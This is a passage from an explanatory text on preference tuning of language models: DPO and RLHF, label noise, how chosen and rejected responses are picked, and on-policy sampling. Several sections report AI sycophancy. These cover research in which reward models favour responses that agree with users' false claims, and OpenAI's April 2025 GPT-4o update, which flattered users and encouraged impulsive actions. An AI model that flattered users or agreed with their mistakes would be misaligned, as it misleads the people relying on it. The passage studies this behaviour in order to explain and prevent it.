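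AI judges are known to favour a response because it comes first or second, and developers can reduce this bias by randomising the order. To find other biases, developers need to compare the judge's choices with human labels, and they should do this separately for each kind of prompt. If the user is mistaken in 10% of pairs, a judge could agree with careful humans on 90% of all pairs and still choose the wrong response every time the user is mistaken.

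User signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down cost almost nothing to collect once a product has many users, and they come from real requests. But each rating applies to a single response, so it doesn't provide a preference pair. Usually only one person rates each response, so a developer can't calculate agreement between raters as with commissioned labels. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't, and they rate the response immediately, before they know whether the advice worked.

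Users who give a thumbs up or down are usually rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that raters reward agreement more in this situation, because an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. If they are right, thumbs data will favour agreement more than labels from independent raters do.

### Random errors weaken the lesson

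Suppose careful judges would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, but 20% of the labels come out reversed because of slips. With P as the true preference and η as the share of reversed labels, A wins in the data at a rate of

(1 − η) · P + η · (1 − P) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. It falls by more than half, from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but the better response still has the higher reward. For this pair, the effect on the optimal policy is the same as raising β from 0.1 to 0.21 with correct labels.

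| True preference | Preference in the data | True reward gap | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Reversed labels shrink the reward gap most when the preference is clear. If 20% of labels are reversed, no response can win more than 80% of the time, so the gap never exceeds 1.39. A dangerous answer that nearly everyone would reject therefore looks only moderately worse than one with a minor flaw.

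Extra labels for the same pair help if the raters' errors are independent. In the example, a single label favours A 74% of the time and the majority of five labels favours A 89% of the time, almost as often as a single label would if none were reversed.

A developer who knows the share of reversed labels, ε, can also correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula, in which L(A, B) is the DPO loss with A as the chosen response:

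L_corrected = [(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the second term cancels the contribution of the reversed labels. However, the correction is vulnerable to errors in the estimate of ε. If judges' real preferences split 74 to 26 and the developer assumes that 20% of the labels are reversed, the correction turns a moderate preference into a 90-to-10 one.

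Three experiments measured how DPO performs when researchers reverse labels at random. They used different models, datasets and opponents, so only the trend within each row is comparable.

| Experiment | Opponent | DPO's win rate (share of labels reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 1.5-billion-parameter model | DPO without reversed labels | 50.0% (0), 45.9% (10%), 41.7% (20%), 34.5% (30%) |
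| Wang and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model | SFT model | 85.4% (0), 80.4% (20%), 69.8% (40%) |
| Kim and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter model | Chosen responses in the dataset | 43.8% (0), 36.2% (30%), 27.0% (60%) |

The second row fits the calculation well. With 40% of labels reversed, DPO still beat the SFT model, though by a smaller margin. Those reversals came on top of any errors already in the data, so if a fifth of the labels were wrong to begin with, reversing 40% at random would leave 44% wrong. The 60% condition in the last row goes beyond ordinary noise, because it turns a true preference of 0.9 into 0.42 and the labels then favour the other response.

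Wang and colleagues found a similar decline for the reward models used in RLHF. On the same dialogue data, they had a reward model pick the best of 20 answers from the SFT model. The picks beat the SFT model's default answers 80.0% of the time with the original labels, 78.3% with 20% of them reversed and 69.7% with 40% reversed.

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the loss correction undid only part of the damage, even though it used the exact share of reversed labels. With 30% of labels reversed, it raised the win rate from 34.5% to 40.0%. Their own method, which gives less weight to labels that conflict with the partly trained model's preferences, reached 55.1%. But at best, only about half of the labels it flagged had been reversed, and it found only about 30% of the reversed labels.

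Such detection has a mathematical limit. If 90% of people prefer one response in a pair, and a label is equally likely to be honest or reversed, a method that sees only that label will be wrong at least 10% of the time about whether it was reversed. This holds even if the method has perfect knowledge of the true preferences, because a label that looks wrong may come from the minority who really prefer the other response.

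### Systematic errors teach a different lesson

Now suppose the reversals follow a pattern. Among 1,000 pairs with a true preference of 0.9, there are 200 in which the worse response agrees with a user's mistake, and raters reverse the label every time. The better response still wins 74% of comparisons overall, as before, but it wins 90% in the first 800 pairs and only 10% in the other 200, where the implied reward gap is −2.20. A model that can recognise the pattern will learn to agree with users' mistakes and be accurate otherwise, and more labels from the same raters will reinforce this behaviour.

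Luo and colleagues compared both kinds of labelling error in simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. With correct labels, the angle between the true weights and the ones DPO learned was about 9 degrees. It averaged about 22 degrees when 10% to 40% of the labels were wrong at random, and was about 34 degrees when the errors depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting the loss for the overall error rate brought the size of the learned weights closer to the true size but barely changed the angle for either kind of error.

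Kim and colleagues argue that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences. This is true of uncertainty caused by shared biases and real disagreement. But slips unrelated to the content of the responses average out over many pairs, at least for the ranking of the responses.

### How a preference for agreement becomes a reward

Shapira and colleagues explain in two steps how raters' preference for agreement can make a model more sycophantic. The first step is reward learning. On prompts where the user is wrong, the relative reward of agreeing and correcting responses depends only on pairs that contrast the two. Each pair has a log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data is unlimited, agreeing responses earn the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

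Strong preferences count for more in this average. Suppose raters favour the agreeing response 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, and the correcting response 99% of the time in a tenth pair. The average log-odds in favour of agreeing is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.1, so correction gets the higher reward even though raters prefer agreement in most of the comparisons.

The second step is policy training. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim in 30% of its answers, and agreement earns 0.41 more reward than correction, the gap implied by a 60-to-40 preference. If the rewards are otherwise equal, the optimal policy agrees 39% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1. A model that almost never agreed with the claim before training would change far less at β = 1, because it would have few agreeing answers to amplify. When rewards vary within each kind of response,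 a few agreeing answers with very high scores can also make up most of the policy's output at low β, even if agreement scores worse on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more samples made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the rest.

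The experiment supports the second step better than the first. It measures which responses reward models score highly, not which ones their raters preferred, and reward models can introduce errors of their own. The responses also came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may be less natural than ordinary answers.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above it is 0.41, which returns the rate to 30%. They did not test the penalty in training, and it depends on a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against a faulty one could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

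### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the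 primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI described the thumbs data in its first account as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but in its second as an additional reward signal introduced in this update. Both can be true if earlier models used the data in some other way. OpenAI published neither the weight of the new signal nor a test of the update without it, so how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

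Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like it. These tests were a poor independent check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used as a reward in training. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

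Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce smaller updates with their known limitations. It did not commit to ending training on user feedback, but said it was revising how it collects and uses that feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This addresses the right problem, but long-term satisfaction is harder than a click to trace to a single response.

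## Choosing the better and the worse response in each pair

A prompt usually has more than two candidate responses, so the developer has to pick one to mark as chosen and one as rejected. The developer may want a better chosen response, a worse rejected response or a wider gap between them, but these cost different amounts. A very good response may require a large model or an expert, while a small model can produce bad ones almost for free. Two sets of experiments on the same starting model have led to conflicting advice about which to pay for.

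### What the DPO optimum implies

Pan and colleagues argue for improving the chosen responses. They start from the DPO optimum given earlier, which reweights the reference policy by the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the reference probabilities cancel and the optimum is the distribution of chosen responses, so the trained model is exactly as good as its chosen responses.

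In their account, rejected responses matter less than chosen ones. Two sets of rejected responses give similar ratios if they differ only in kinds of answer that are rare among the chosen responses. For example, replacing incoherent answers with even more incoherent ones would change little.

However, the formula doesn't make the quality of the chosen responses a general ceiling. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly half the time, and correct and incorrect answers are otherwise alike. The optimum then depends on how common correct answers are on each side of the pairs:

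| Correct among chosen | Correct among rejected | Correct at the optimum, β = 1 | Correct at the optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% | above 99% |
| 30% | 20% | 63% | above 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The model still improves when only 30% of the chosen responses are correct, because correct answers are even rarer among the rejected ones. SFT on the same chosen responses would lower its accuracy towards 30%. The model learns nothing about correctness from chosen responses that are right 90% of the time if the rejected ones are right just as often. The formula therefore supports learning from differences at least as much as learning from good examples.

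### Better chosen responses against a wider gap

Pan and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but not preference tuning. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model and sorted them into five levels: best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations of levels with β = 0.1 and averaged the results over three runs.

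The table shows what the model gained from changing each response in the pair. In the middle column, the chosen response goes from low to best while the rejected one stays at worst. In the right-hand column, the rejected response goes from high to worst while the chosen one stays at best.

| Test | Gain from better chosen responses | Gain from worse rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (chat) | 10.7 | 2.9 |
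| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. On this test, improving the chosen responses helped much more than worsening the rejected ones, even though the average reward of the chosen responses rose by only 4.0 points while the average for the rejected responses fell by 5.3. On mathematics and checkable instructions, worsening the rejected responses helped slightly more.

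Pan and colleagues used five benchmarks and two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Open Assistant 2, which gives ten series of scores. The best chosen responses gave the highest score in all ten. In five of them, though, the score dropped by up to 0.7 points at some step as the chosen responses improved, so the improvement was less regular than they suggest by calling it universal. They also report no steady trend for rejected responses, which is true of Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback three of the five scores rose at every step as the rejected responses got worse.

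Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one also widens the gap, so these runs can't fully separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap. Another experiment on UltraFeedback separated them by changing both sides of the pairs. The first two rows below compare runs with better and worse chosen responses but nearly the same gap. The last two compare runs with identical chosen responses and different gaps.

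| Change | Chosen reward | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, large gap | +2.17 | +0.09 | +8.7 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Better chosen, small gap | +3.03 | −0.15 | +7.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| Gap widened from 1.92 to 3.54 | 0 | +1.62 | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Gap widened from 1.34 to 4.51 | 0 | +3.17 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Higher-quality chosen responses give better results on every test. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 from a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. They describe the quality of the chosen responses as held constant, but those in the wide-gap runs had average rewards 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, so the estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 are more reliable.

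The chat results may overstate how much higher-quality responses help in general. A reward model ranked the responses by quality, and a language model graded the chat test. If both models give higher scores to the same style, selecting responses with the reward model will raise the chat scores.

### When DPO reduces to SFT

If chosen responses matter this much, the rejected ones might seem unnecessary. Pan and colleagues show that this is nearly true in one special case, where the chosen responses are fixed and each rejected response is a random draw from the current policy. When the implicit rewards are small, every pair has about the same weight in the DPO update. The update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the random draw. Averaged over many draws, the second effect cancels out, because

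Σ_y π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum has no gradient. What remains is approximately

∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) · ∇ [ L_SFT + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

or SFT on the chosen responses with a weak penalty for drift.

The experiments support this. When the best UltraFeedback responses were used as the chosen responses, DPO with newly sampled rejected responses scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and SFT scored 35.8. The two methods scored within a point of each other on the other four tests.

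Ordinary DPO with the same chosen responses and the worst response as the rejected one had a similar chat score of 36.5, but beat SFT by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. The equivalence with SFT therefore depends on the rejected response being a random sample. A rejected response that a judge has identified as bad adds information that the chosen response doesn't contain.

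### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even when neither is better than its own. SFT on the chosen response would not help the model in that case and might make it worse.

In their simplest test, Geng and colleagues measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, averaged 5.9 headings when asked to include some. They trained it on answers with exactly two, three or nine headings.

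| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the number of headings, as expected. Preference tuning on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two increased it almost fourteenfold, and the control runs show that the direction of the preference caused the increase. The pairs taught the model that more headings are better, but not where to stop. In the example Geng and colleagues print, the trained model puts nearly every word in bold.

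This result also shows the limits of a theorem by Pan and colleagues, which states that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if it isn't in the preference data. None of the training answers had 81 headings. The proof treats each response's probability as if it could change independently, but in a neural network the same parameters affect many responses.

Geng and colleagues found smaller gains in general quality. They kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DPO on pairs of these responses raised that model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 54.0. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's, which raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the preference reversed instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the 8B model's own answers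 lowered it to 62.7.

### Replacing an expensive dataset with a cheap one

The most useful experiment for a developer starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model Pan and colleagues also used. The original preference data for this model, the Tülu 3 dataset, contains responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored these responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They didn't use a judge, and generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

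| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |

Tuning on the cheaper pairs worked about as well as tuning on the original data. The difference of 0.4 points is too small to show that either is better, because Geng and colleagues tried several settings and kept the best of several random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done. The result also held for another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which averaged 55.0 with the cheaper pairs and 54.8 with the original data.

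Using GPT-4o as a judge added little to the rule of always choosing the larger model's response. When GPT-4o compared the Qwen responses, it preferred the larger model's 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9.

Qwen 2.5 3B is only partly a weak source. Its average of 57.5 is close to the SFT model's, but it scored higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including MATH (63.1 against 31.2). The tuned model gained an average of 8.1 points on those seven and 2.6 on the other four, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a model with better skills. But imitation can't easily explain why the tuned model's IFEval score rose from 71.3 to 78.6, since Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0.

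The average safety score across six tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 with the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and to 87.3 with the Tülu 3 data. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so Geng and colleagues suspect that it gave the worse response on these prompts. A developer who always prefers the larger model's response is assuming that this model is better at everything the developer cares about.

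### Why a weak pair can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation, using a linear classifier instead of a language model. The student, θ_0, learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, θ_c, to those of a weaker teacher, θ_r. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the correct one, so that a higher α means better accuracy. With the teachers scaled to length one, the average effect of training is to move the student along a straight line:

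θ_new = θ_0 + λ · (θ_c − θ_r)

The amount of training determines λ. Because the chosen teacher is better, the difference between the teachers points partly towards the correct classifier, even if both are poor. The student starts to improve if

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α_0²) > α_0 · E

where E measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. If those errors are unrelated and the classifier has many dimensions, E is close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

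The guaranteed gain can be tiny, though. If the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 80.0% to about 80.2%. Training much longer lowers its accuracy towards 57%, worse than either teacher, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors along with the useful difference. The theory explains why weak pairs can help and why training on them has to stop, but not why the gains on Tülu-3-8B-SFT were so large. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is doubtful for language models trained on similar data.

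### Whether a minimum quality reconciles the findings

Geng and colleagues studied how response quality interacts with the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They made preference datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pairing supplied the chosen responses. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5, and the gap was the difference between the two models' average ratings.

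Performance after DPO rose with the gap between the chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairs with a chosen response from Qwen 1.5B and a rejected one from Qwen 0.5B helped less than their gap would predict, probably because the 1.5B model was much weaker than the starting model. Once the chosen responses reached the starting model's level, better ones added little. Geng and colleagues took the best result for each model that supplied chosen responses, which should have favoured the 72B model because it could be paired with six smaller models and the 3B model with only two.

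These findings suggest a way to reconcile the two groups' advice. In Pan and colleagues' data, improving the weaker chosen responses helped a lot, while further widening the gaps between chosen and rejected responses added little. Both results would make sense if many of those chosen responses were below the starting model's level and the gaps were already large enough.

A quality threshold probably isn't the whole explanation, at least for chat. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 35.8, so those responses were well above the starting model's level. Yet replacing high chosen responses with the best ones in DPO added 5.6 points, with no sign of levelling off. It is unclear whether the high responses were already above the threshold, because Pan and colleagues don't give a reward score for the starting model's own answers. Scoring those answers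 with the same reward model would be a simple way to find out.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 is one of the 11 tests in Geng and colleagues' average, so a gain of 8 points there raises the average by about 0.7 points. A developer who mainly wants better chat answers has more reason to obtain excellent chosen responses than one who wants a broad improvement.

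High-quality responses don't make up for a poor contrast between them. Pairing the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse than it was before DPO, which none of the other 19 pairings did. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses behaviour that the model should learn.

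### Selecting responses by their reward

A developer with a reward model can also sample many responses from a single model and score them, usually taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that this works less well as the number of samples grows. With 5 to 200 samples per prompt, performance fluctuated or declined for the four models they tested, all versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

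Xiao and colleagues then drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. For each prompt, they took the responses closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side, plus the highest and lowest. These seven positions give 21 pairs. They trained each of the four models on every kind of pair and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2.

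The best rejected response was usually the one with a reward two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards follow a normal distribution, about four or five of the 200 responses score lower. The chosen response worked best at two standard deviations above the mean or at the maximum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the responses at plus and minus two standard deviations gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the highest with the lowest. Narrowing the gap by pairing a chosen response at plus two standard deviations with a rejected one at plus one lowered the win rate to 34.6%.

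Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss. The model could easily tell the two apart, but it learned less that carried over to new prompts. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Very low-scoring responses may also have obvious faults that the model rarely produces, in which case making them less likely would do little to improve its normal answers.

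For practical use, they recommend drawing five responses and rejecting the lowest-scoring one, then drawing as many more as the budget allows and choosing the highest-scoring of all. They describe the lowest of five as a good stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, however, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and reaching two takes about 30 samples. The recommendation may still work, but its success suggests that a fairly wide range of bad responses can serve as the rejected one.

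The benefit of a large sampling budget is also uncertain. With 400 samples per prompt, the recommended method gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%. This is 7.1 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 400 samples, but only 0.9 points higher than an earlier published result that used five samples per prompt. Nearly all of the 7.1-point gain therefore comes from avoiding a harmful way of using the extra samples.

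These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, who got their best results on UltraFeedback when they used the worst of five responses as the rejected one. The worst of five is usually a poor answer, whereas the worst of 200 may be an outlier.

### Mixing in the starting model's own responses

Pan and colleagues tried a use of sampling that takes less compute. They replaced 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included a response from Tülu-3-8B-SFT itself. With the best chosen responses, the 10% mixture raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2. It lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7 and hardly changed the other two scores. The 20% mixture was no better than the 10% mixture.

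They conclude that the model's own responses help little when the chosen responses are low quality. They report that the 10% mixture raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 27.7 in that setting. But the baseline scores match those of a run with a different, slightly worse set of chosen responses. The run that appears to be the right comparison scored 26.7, which would reduce the gain to 1.0 point.

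The reason for the gains is also unclear, because Pan and colleagues describe the procedure in two ways. In their main account, the model's own responses serve only as rejected responses. In their algorithm, the model generates eight responses to a prompt, and if the best one scores higher than the original chosen response, it becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Under that procedure, mixing can also raise the quality of the chosen responses, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of using the model's own text.

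### How Olmo 3 used these ideas

Ettinger and colleagues applied delta learning in the full training pipeline for Olmo 3. For Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, they built 200,000 preference pairs with responses from Qwen3 32B as chosen and from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. Because the two models differ so much in size, a wide gap in quality is likely even without a judge to score the responses. However, if every pair comes from the same two models, the trained model can also learn incidental differences between them.

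For Instruct, the chat version, the developers combined pairs based on model size, pairs ranked by an AI judge, and multi-turn conversations. They deliberately weakened the rejected responses in the judged pairs because, when all the candidates come from strong models, the judge may be choosing between two good responses that differ too little to make a useful pair.

As reported earlier, DPO roughly doubled the 7-billion-parameter chat model's AlpacaEval 2 score and greatly improved its math, but hardly changed its IFEval and safety scores and made it more sycophantic. Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained 7.3 points on IFEval from its cheap pairs, but it started about ten points lower than the chat model. These before-and-after scores reflect both the pairs and the training settings, including the decision to stop DPO early.

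Olmo 3 is stronger evidence for a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses than for weak chosen responses, because Qwen3 32B is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter model it helped to train.

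## Using the model's own responses or those of other models

Olmo 3 took many of the responses in its preference pairs from Qwen models. It could also have sampled responses from its own SFT model and had a judge compare them. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained or a recent copy of it, and off-policy otherwise. The choice affects coverage, the extent to which the pairs include the kinds of response the trained model will give.

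### What DPO can learn about a missing response

Suppose a model has four answers to the question about the 9:40 train, and the preference data compares only A with B. A wins 88% of these comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. The model has a separate adjustable score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. The last column shows how the first DPO update changes each score at β = 1, before scaling by the learning rate.

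| Answer | True reward | SFT probability | Role in the pairs | Direct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Leave by 9:10." | 1 | 10% | Usually chosen | up |
| B: the same answer with padding | −1 | 60% | Usually rejected | down |
| C: "Leave by 9:10, or 9:05 if you need a ticket." | 2 | 5% | Absent | 0 |
| D: "Leave by 9:20." | −2 | 25% | Absent | 0 |

The loss contains no term for C or D, so DPO has no direct signal that C is the best answer or that D would make the user miss the train. Pan and colleagues' theorem that absent responses keep their probability assumes that each probability can change separately. That isn't quite true even in this small example, because the probabilities must add up to one. At the optimum of training, C and D have risen by the same factor, C from 5% to 6% and D from 25% to 32%.

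In a language model, training on A would probably make C even more likely, because the two start with the same words. Such indirect effects can help or harm, and the pairs don't determine which.

Adding a response to the pairs lets DPO correct its probability up or down. Under the same assumption, Pan and colleagues show that a response becomes more likely if it wins more often in the data than the current model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often. A good response that wins 70% of its comparisons therefore loses probability if the model already predicts 80%.

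### Sampling afresh, and what it costs

RLHF reduces the coverage problem because its reward model scores new responses throughout training. This requires no new human labels, but it does require time to generate the responses and a reward model that is accurate on responses it hasn't seen.

Iterative DPO approximates this process in rounds:

1. The developer fits a reward model to the existing pairs or chooses an AI judge.
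2. The current policy generates several responses to each prompt.
3. The reward model or judge picks a better and a worse response.
4. The developer runs DPO on the new pairs, then repeats steps 2 to 4 with the updated policy, usually on new prompts.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied s, the number of training updates between refreshes of the generating model's weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, and on chat, with a reward model scoring the responses. GPT-4o judged the chat results below.

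| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | not reported | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The run without refreshes also used responses from the starting model, so its lower scores reflect outdated responses rather than another model's style. Refreshing at every step was unnecessary for mathematics. For chat, the evidence on s = 10 is mixed, since it trailed s = 1 on Arena-Hard by 7 points with GPT-4o as judge but by less than 2 with an older GPT-4 model.

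Less frequent refreshes save time because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next s updates in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in these single-task runs. In a smaller experiment in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours and ordinary DPO took 0.92 hours.

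Generation costs much more when responses involve tool use. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that researches questions on the web. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They also ran a single round of DPO on about 21,000 pairs sampled from the SFT model, which raised its score on GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks, from 47.6 to 51.5. They report no search fees for this recipe, which seems to leave out the searches the model made while generating the pairs.

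Some of the gain from iterative DPO may come from the separate reward model rather than from fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model they had trained to stand in for the human judge. They averaged each method's win rates against the SFT model's answers and against the dataset's chosen responses. Ordinary DPO scored 63.3%, while iterative DPO scored 41.2%, 61.8% and 72.7% after its three rounds. They then fitted a reward model to the original pairs and used its estimated preferences as soft labels for those pairs, without generating new responses. This scored 68.0%, achieving about half of iterative DPO's final gain over ordinary DPO.

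Iterative DPO also depends heavily on that reward model. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai reversed 45% of the original labels, iterative DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell from 24% after the first round to 17% after the third, while ordinary DPO's was 52%. With 30% of labels reversed, three rounds of iterative DPO did slightly better than ordinary DPO, with a win rate of 67% compared with 66%.

### How coverage can improve from round to round

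Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain mathematically why fresh samples help. They describe each response by a list of features, φ, and assume that the policy has the form

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ · φ(x, y))

where θ is the list of weights to learn. Their coverage coefficient C compares how much the features vary under the target policy and under the policy that generates the data. It is the smallest number for which the variation under the target is at most C times as large in every direction. If the target policy often mentions tickets and the SFT model almost never does, C is large, and most of the SFT model's samples carry no information about that feature.

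The first batch of labels moves the policy part of the way to the target. The new policy mentions tickets more often, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons and gives a more accurate estimate, and so on. To bring the error in θ down to ε, the number of labelled pairs grows roughly as follows, where R limits how far the target can be from the SFT model:

- fixed pairs from the SFT model: C/ε²
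- fresh pairs in each round: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

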